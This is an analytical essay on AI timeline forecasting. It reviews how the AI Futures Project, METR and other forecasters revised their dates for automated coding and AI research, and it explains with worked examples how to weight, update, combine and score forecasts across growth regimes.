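In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes time D, the curve reaches infinity after 10D, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user started the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035. The 10% figure strongly affected the result, yet the forecasters had treated it as certain and given little reason for it. titotal also showed that the model didn't reproduce past time horizons and that many other curves fitted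 the data equally well.

The forecasters replied that much of the mismatch with the past came from a bug. After all the corrections, the median date for a superhuman coder in this version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. But they defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They relied partly on the argument, which METR also accepts, that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon. They also expected the skills needed for very long tasks to carry over from one task to another.

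The argument about infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend or by how much. Thirteen months after publication, the superexponential curve gave a horizon of 2.4 hours, and an exponential with the same first doubling time gave 1.9 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that month was 3.1 hours, above both, and the gap between the curves was far too small to tell from METR's data which was right. After 36 months, the superexponential gives about 10,000 hours and the exponential gives 64.

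### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the old model. It first models the automation of coding, up to an Automated Coder, which is an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then models improvements in AI's research taste until AI can replace the human researchers too. Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. With median settings, the new model's forecast for a superhuman coder was almost five years later than the old model's.

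| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less feedback before AI fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |

The old model left out β, so it assumed that if AI doubled the productivity of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The equations above are designed to prevent both this error and the omission of experiment compute.

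The new model has a threshold much like F = 1. Beyond it, better research taste alone, with no extra compute or coding, would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. This happens in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so the feedback loop slows down.

Each forecaster chooses different settings for the model and adjusts its output by judgement. The table gives the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two who have published theirs the longest.

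| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces all human researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row understates the change, because replacing all the researchers is harder than replacing the coders.

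Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 after METR revised its task suite and measured new models. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about what the measure means, and at four months per doubling it brings the forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

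### The switch to coding uplift

By August the forecasters wanted a measure with a clearer finishing line. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore introduced coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

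time to Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is uplift today, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the coders, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The date is sensitive to today's uplift, which is poorly known. If uplift was 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey, the date becomes September 2027. If it was 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, the date becomes the spring of 2030.

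In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was above trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but the target level of uplift is further away than it appears.

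The forecasters also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but this agreement is limited evidence because the same people chose the settings for all three.

### The November forecast

After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast 2027, assuming companies don't deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

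They checked the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up in labour that Anthropic's staff report gave mid-2028. They also selected the simulations from their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and the median date in these was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster all along.

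Keeping only those simulations treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If 4% was a fair starting point and METR's evidence was five times as likely with a speed-up that large as without one, the chance would rise to 17%. If the evidence was 20 times as likely, the chance would rise to 45%. Lifland and colleagues can reasonably go higher if they no longer trust the model that produced the 4%, but then they should also have less trust in the dates it gives after filtering.

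The straight-line extrapolation of research taste has less of this weakness. It gives 2027 without assuming any further acceleration, so F doesn't have to be above 1 for the forecast to hold, but the recent pace has to be real and to continue.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa thought that the AI Futures Project's model, with 33 parameters, was hard to understand and too sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve, which could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Kwa's alternative, which has eight:

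dS/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (K/(CS))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute. The fraction of research tasks that AI can do is f, K is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and v is how quickly automation then spreads. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so their labour on each is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). This factor is 2 when f is 50% and 100 when f is 99%.

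Research speeds up much less than labour does. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so multiplying labour by 100 makes research less than three times as fast. Kwa also assumes that f never quite reaches 100%, which rules out superexponential growth unless the inputs themselves grow superexponentially.

The median date for 99% automation is still 2032, and feedback has surprisingly little to do with it. If software efficiency simply kept rising fivefold a year, with f at about 37% in January 2026 and the other settings in the middle of their ranges, 99% automation would arrive around the start of 2032. In the full model, feedback and growing inputs roughly make up for ideas becoming harder to find. The date is most sensitive to β and v. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

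METR's November estimate fits Kwa's settings poorly. If α is 0.2, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about 32 times the labour. That would mean AI was already doing 97% of the research tasks, while Kwa's starting range for January was 25% to 50%. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI caused less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR thinks.

### Erdil's case for 2040

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself with a fixed stock of compute and little new outside data. This requires F to stay above 1 while efficiency rises by many orders of magnitude, enough to fit roughly ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies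 at most a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Erdil's forecast allows for continued AI progress in the near term. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His forecast is also a mixture of scenarios, with a median of 2040 and a substantial chance of an explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast differs mainly in the probabilities it assigns to each scenario. Patel reports that both men consider the difference in probability fairly small, and that either probability is high enough to make a plan necessary.

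Other forecasters' views were closer to Erdil's before the 2026 evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### Learning from data or fitting every result

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier again. The December 2025 delay came mostly from correcting the model, as the project said, while the April and November 2026 revisions responded mainly to new measurements. Correcting the model's structure can move its forecast by five years, so the forecast is much less certain than the simulations suggest, because they vary only the parameters.

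The model is flexible but still testable. In August it gave a low probability to a specific result that METR reported three months later. It is unclear how badly the forecast failed, because the model gave a much higher probability to an AI-driven speed-up near the bottom of METR's range.

A bigger problem is that the forecasters can choose a new anchor after each surprise. They have relied on time horizon, then on coding uplift and revenue, and then on METR's estimate of the pace. Each change had a good reason, but each also makes it harder to score the earlier versions. They could address this by keeping every published version unchanged and recording the probability it gave to each later measurement. Testing on older data won't help much because, as Kwa points out, AI did so little research before 2025 that those data contain almost none of the effect these models describe.

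### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful number would be how much a one-point rise in ECI increases research effort. A company could estimate this with a randomised trial in which some teams use a newer model and others an older one. By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, an increase well above 15% per point would mean that the loop was self-sustaining at that moment, while one well below 15% would support a steeper but still exponential trend.

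That threshold assumes r is 1, so companies would also need to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how fast their research effort is growing. Estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, a range wide enough to reverse the conclusion. If efficiency is rising tenfold while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, close to what Anthropic's staff report.

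Spending gives another check. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the gain in effort per ECI point is roughly γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one, and the best available estimate is 0.15 to 0.3. With r at 1, the loop would be self-sustaining only if running AI researchers took at least half of research spending. No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July that the part of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting level.

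To find out where an acceleration would stop, a company could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. As a much cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

In a self-sustaining loop, progress keeps accelerating while outside inputs stay constant. This hasn't been tested so far, because companies have added staff and chips every year. OpenAI's 2025 spending plans implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. If that happens and its algorithms still improve at an increasing rate, that would be strong evidence that F is above 1.

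## Setting the weights and reporting the forecast

Until companies publish those measurements, forecasters have to choose regimes and weights with the evidence they have. Each new regime adds a weight, a pace and a range of uncertainty, all partly guesswork, so forecasters should add a regime only for good reason.

### The bar for adding a regime

A regime needs a stated mechanism, because without one nobody can work out when it would begin, how fast progress would be, or which observations would count against it. The regime must also make enough difference by the forecast date to matter. A feedback loop that adds two or three points to an index in six months hardly affects a forecast for next summer, but it can largely determine one for 2030.

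Whether the regime gets more than a token weight should then depend on three kinds of evidence. An input or cause should have measurably changed, the effect should appear in more than one independent measure, and a model that includes the regime should predict new results better than a single trend does. The table applies all five tests to two regimes.

| Test | Slower growth in compute from about 2028 | AI speeding up its own development |
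|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Chips, power and money can't grow fivefold a year for long | Better AI does more of the research that produces better AI |
| Measured change in the cause | None yet, though OpenAI's 2025 spending plans implied one | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| Independent measures | None yet | The AECI rose about twice as fast, but the ECI had no comparable break |
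| Out-of-sample predictions | Impossible to test yet | No one has shown an advantage over a single trend |
| Effect on the forecast | None for 2027, large for 2031 | Small over six months, large after two years |

A regime with a low weight can also be worth including because of its consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Suppose a planner gives rapid progress a weight of 14% and uses the slow-progress figure for everything else. Rapid progress then contributes 0.14 percentage points of risk, about two thirds of the total, and everything else contributes 0.07.

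### Limits that past data can't show

The compute slowdown fails the evidence tests because it hasn't started. A forecaster can still include it if progress depends on compute, compute can't keep growing at its present rate until the forecast date, and no known substitute would fully replace it. At fivefold growth a year, one company's computing campus would need 163 gigawatts in 2030, so the limit matters for a 2031 forecast but not for a 2027 one.

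The weight on a slowdown scenario should reflect both the chance that a limit takes hold and the chance that substitutes fail to make up for it. If there is a 75% chance that compute growth halves by the start of 2028, and a 40% chance that better algorithms fail to compensate if it does, the slowdown scenario gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. The second factor matters because a real limit may not slow overall progress. The supply of public text limited pretraining, but better curation and reinforcement learning have so far provided other ways to improve models.

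### The first weights

Base rates are a good starting point for the weights. Lindy's law gives about a 30% chance that AI's current trend ends within three years if it began in 2019, and 53% if it began in April 2024. For a jump, the forecaster can use the yearly rates of jumps in older technologies and in the ECI.

Suppose an index like the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year, and a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants to predict its gain by the end of 2029. The forecaster puts the chance that the trend will change at 50%, near the top of that range, and splits it between a slowdown (30%) and feedback (20%). In the slowdown regime, the pace halves at the start of 2028. In the feedback regime, the pace starts at 18 points a year and rises by half every year.

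| Regime | First weight | Expected gain after 3 months | After 6 months | After 3 years | Standard deviation after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 50% | 3.75 | 7.5 | 45 | 8 |
| Slowdown | 30% | 3.75 | 7.5 | 30 | 8 |
| Feedback | 20% | 4.7 | 10 | 105 | 25 |

### Updating on two new models

Two new models then come out. The first, after three months, is 5 points above the starting level, and the second, after six months, is 9 points above it. Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

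new wₖ = wₖLₖ / Σ wⱼLⱼ

Here Lₖ is the likelihood, which measures how strongly regime k predicted the results. If individual models scatter around their expected score in a bell curve with a standard deviation s of 1.5 points, the likelihood of one result x is:

L = exp(−(x − μ)²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π))

μ is the gain the regime predicted for that date. The forecaster multiplies the likelihoods of the two results, then multiplies by the first weight.

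| Regime | Likelihood of the first result | Likelihood of the second | Both, times the first weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 0.188 | 0.161 | 0.0152 | 43% |
| Slowdown | 0.188 | 0.161 | 0.0091 | 26% |
| Feedback | 0.261 | 0.213 | 0.0111 | 31% |

To find the median, the forecaster looks for the gain that has half the total probability below it. A gain of 46 points is close to the median. It is above 55% of the outcomes if the trend continues, 98% of those in a slowdown and 1% of those with feedback. Weighting these shares by the scenario probabilities gives 0.43 × 0.55 + 0.26 × 0.98 + 0.31 × 0.01, or about 0.49. The forecaster can find the other percentiles in the same way.

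| Gain by the end of 2029 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new results | 26 | 43 | 105 |
| After the new results | 27 | 46 | 117 |

The ratio of the trend's weight to the slowdown's is still five to three. Both regimes predict the same scores until 2028, so before then only news about the inputs can distinguish them, such as cancelled data centres or a fall in AI companies' revenue.

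### The same results with different priors

Two other forecasters use the same regimes and see the same models. One doubts feedback and starts with 60% on the trend, 35% on a slowdown and 5% on feedback. The other expects feedback and starts with 35% on the trend, 15% on a slowdown and 50% on feedback.

| Forecaster | Weight on feedback, before and after | 10th percentile, after | Median, before and after | 90th percentile, after |
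|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 5%, then 9% | 25 | 41, then 41 | 60 |
| First forecaster | 20%, then 31% | 27 | 43, then 46 | 117 |
| Confident | 50%, then 65% | 34 | 59, then 86 | 130 |

The new results are only 1.8 times as likely under feedback as under the trend, so the three forecasters still disagree widely. The doubtful forecaster would need about five such pairs of results in a row to reach even odds. The gap between the starting weights is realistic, since Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree almost as widely about a software-only singularity.

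Later results will be more informative, because after a year the two regimes are seven points apart, nearly five times the scatter of individual models. But the example also assumes that we know the exact pace in each regime. A steady trend of 18 points a year, only slightly faster than the old one, would fit the two results better than feedback.

Results can also share an error. If both models come from one company and benefit from the same training method, the second result partly repeats the first. If the second result added nothing new, the first forecaster's weight on feedback would rise to 26% instead of 31%. The forecaster also shouldn't count the same evidence twice, for instance by using METR's assessment of Anthropic both to choose the initial weight and to update it.

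### Combining forecasts from several methods

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that a simple average of forecasts of the same quantity often does better than a combination with more sophisticated weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The natural approach is to give the most accurate methods the most weight, and in 1969 the economists Bates and Granger suggested weights in inverse proportion to each method's past squared error.

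*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's 2009 explanation. If the best weights are close to equal, using them instead of equal weights can reduce the forecast error only slightly, and mistakes in estimating them can increase it by more. Suppose two methods make independent, unbiased errors, with average squared errors of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which reduce the average squared error to 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse. If the forecaster estimates the weights from past errors and is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average squared error rises to 0.7. The forecaster would need roughly 23 past forecasts from each method for the estimated weights to match equal weights.

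Estimated weights also fail when the world changes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists structural breaks as one cause of unstable weights. Another is that all the methods predict poorly, which makes the best weights nearly equal. Weights that change over time can help after a break, but they are noisy when estimated from a short recent record. Estimation works better with a lot of data. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, the runner-up learned its weights from features of the series.

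Researchers disagree about how much estimating the weights harms a forecast. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that in large samples it adds almost no variability compared with the uncertainty in the underlying models. If so, a forecaster gains more from improving the models than from adjusting the weights.

Neither argument justifies weighting every regime equally. The research compares methods of predicting the same outcome, which usually give similar answers, while regimes are rival claims about what will happen and can be very far apart. Equal weights would also make the forecast depend on how the forecaster divided up the possibilities. Splitting the slowdown into a mild and a severe version, for example, would raise its share from a third to a half. Equal weights are more suitable for averaging different people's forecasts. The three forecasters above give the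 feedback regime weights of 9%, 31% and 65%, and a reader with no reason to prefer any of them could use the average, 35%.

Forecasters can also use statistical criteria to weight the curves instead of choosing one. With the BIC, each curve's weight is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its BIC and the lowest one. For the ECI records up to March, April and June 2026, the single line gets 85%, 44% and 59% of the weight, and the bent line gets the rest. In April, the weighted average would have put the index at 176 points at the end of the year, whereas choosing the curve with the lowest BIC would have meant switching from the single line's 170 to the bent line's 180.

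No one can estimate weights from past accuracy for a milestone that hasn't happened, so the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* justifies its weights by argument. It gives coding uplift the most weight because its endpoint is clearer and it grows closer to exponentially with effective compute than time horizon does. Time horizon's main advantage is that it is easier to measure. The forecasters then adjust for possible errors in the model. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered the forecast probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

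### Scoring a mixture against a single trend

Forecasters can compare the two approaches with a log score, the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to the mathematics olympiad result that AI later achieved, for a score of −3.8. Domain experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of −2.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

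For a quantity such as an index, the score uses the height of the forecast's probability curve at the actual value. The table shows scores for the first forecaster's original mixture and for two single-trend forecasts, both centred on a gain of 45 points. The narrow one has a standard deviation of 8 points and the wide one 20.

| Actual gain by the end of 2029 | Narrow trend | Wide trend | Mixture |
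|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | −4.8 | −4.2 | −3.9 |
| 45 points | −3.0 | −3.9 | −3.6 |
| 60 points | −4.8 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| 105 points | −31.1 | −8.4 | −5.7 |

The narrow trend scores best if progress stays on course but very badly if progress takes off. Widening the trend removes most of that penalty, so comparing the mixture with only the narrow trend would overstate the mixture's advantage. If the outcome is 60 points, which falls in the gap between the mixture's regimes, the mixture scores worse than both single trends.

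Including the trend as one regime also limits how much worse the mixture can score than the trend alone if the other regimes are wrong. Because the narrow trend has half the weight, the mixture's curve is always at least half as high as the trend's, so its score on any question can be at most 0.7 worse (the natural logarithm of two). If the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each result, the total shortfall stays below 0.7 over any number of questions. With fixed weights, it could grow to nearly 7 over ten questions.

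A fair test needs both forecasts written down on the same date, as full distributions for the same questions. Some questions should cover a long enough period for the regimes to diverge, because the two approaches will score almost the same over six months. The organisers should also group related questions, such as those about benchmarks that all rise because of one new training method.

### Scenario sets with and without probabilities

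Many government and institute exercises can't be tested this way. The UK government, for example, left likelihoods out of *AI Scenarios 2030*, arguing that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. The method dates from the government's first set of scenarios, in 2023, when officials combined two extremes for each of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures. They narrowed these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

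In the 2026 set, AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. The officials chose how many scenarios to write about each course, so these counts don't imply probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The answers can combine in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because those futures were unlikely. This selection is reasonable for testing a plan, but the remaining scenarios don't cover all the possibilities, so a forecaster can't simply attach weights to them.

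A planner doesn't need probabilities for the scenarios if one plan works acceptably in all of them. If one plan is better in a slowdown and another in a take-off, the choice depends on how likely each scenario is.

Panels can supply those probabilities. Readers can also use the answers Karger and colleagues collected from economists to check whether the growth forecasts for each scenario are consistent with the overall forecast.

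| Scenario for AI in 2030 | Average probability | Middle half of economists | Median forecast of US growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 16.8% to 60% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 31.5% to 64.5% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 6.7% to 20% | 3.3% |

Weighting the three growth figures by the average probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the economists' overall forecast. But for 11% to 21% of individual economists, depending on the question, the overall range was too narrow to fit their own scenario forecasts. For example, if an economist gives a rapid scenario a 30% chance and expects 6% growth in it and 2% otherwise, the difference between scenarios alone gives the forecast a standard deviation of at least 1.8 points. An overall 80% range of 1.5 points either side would be too narrow, because it implies a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points.

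The wording of a question can also change what a probability means. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its expert panel, LEAP, gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert's best answer to the survey question is then 36% if the organisers score squared errors, as LEAP does, and 20% if they score absolute errors.

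The institute corrected its wording and said it had asked about the panel's future votes so that it could score the answers. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that organisers can score. This would let them still test accuracy without confusing a belief about AI with a belief about other experts.

### When a median hides two peaks

Some people expect advanced AI either by about 2030 or much later. They reason that compute is growing exceptionally fast now, so if current methods can produce such AI, they should do so before that growth slows. If they can't, advanced AI may not arrive until researchers find new ideas.

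Suppose someone gives the early case 45%, centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and the late case 55%, centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 8 years. The median is 2039, but that year has only about a 1% chance, compared with 12% for 2030. Raising the weight on the early case to 55% moves the median to 2032. A reader who saw only the medians might think the forecaster had completely changed their mind.

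Probabilities for several dates describe this forecast much better. With the original weights, the chance of advanced AI is 45% by 2033, 51% by 2040 and 73% by 2050. The forecaster can add that the late case has a median of 2050. A planner then knows to prepare for the early case now. The planner also knows that the wait will probably be long if 2033 passes without advanced AI.

A median can also mislead by leaving out the chance that something never happens. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s. These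 figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

### Common errors

Regimes must not overlap if their weights are to add up to one. The UK government says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the future could move from one to another. The causes of faster and slower progress can also occur together. Suppose a forecaster gives feedback a 30% chance and a compute slowdown a 40% chance, and leaves 30% for the old trend. If the two causes are independent, there is a 12% chance that both happen and a 42% chance that neither does. The forecaster has underestimated the chance that the old trend continues and left out the case in which both happen.

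A list of regimes also needs a residual regime for anything the forecaster didn't think of. Suppose the two new models in the worked example had gained only 1 and 2 points, far below every prediction. Bayes' rule would remove nearly all the weight from feedback and share it between the other two regimes, so the weight on the trend would rise from 50% to 62% just as progress stalled. Now suppose the forecaster had kept 5% for a residual regime that spread its prediction for each model evenly from −5 to 20 points. Its weight would rise to about 87%, a clear sign that the list is wrong. Ordinary results shrink the residual's weight almost to zero, but an unexpected regime can begin at any time, so the forecaster should restore that weight from time to time.

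Vivid stories tend to get too much weight because each added detail makes them easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 33% chance of happening as told. Karger and colleagues bundled advances in research, creative work and robotics into their rapid scenario. If rapid progress in thinking tasks has a 30% chance, and robots keep up in 40% of those cases, the full scenario as written has a 12% chance. Their survey avoided this problem by asking which scenario would fit best overall, but respondents could then choose the same scenario while imagining different futures. A forecaster should define a regime by its pace and cause, and ignore other details when setting its weight.

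Finally, weights go out of date. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, since a group's average can shift just because different people answer. In 2025, several of these forecasters moved their AGI dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. For the same reason, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both its first survey and the one nine months later. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, experts moved up by 0.2 points on average and superforecasters by 0.39, while 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

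A forecaster can reasonably revise the weights often, but shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Someone who gives the feedback scenario a weight of 20% today and expects to raise it to 30% by the summer should already be close to 30%. To avoid neglecting the weights or letting them drift, a forecaster can write down in advance which results would change them and by how much, then review them after each major model release or new figure on compute.
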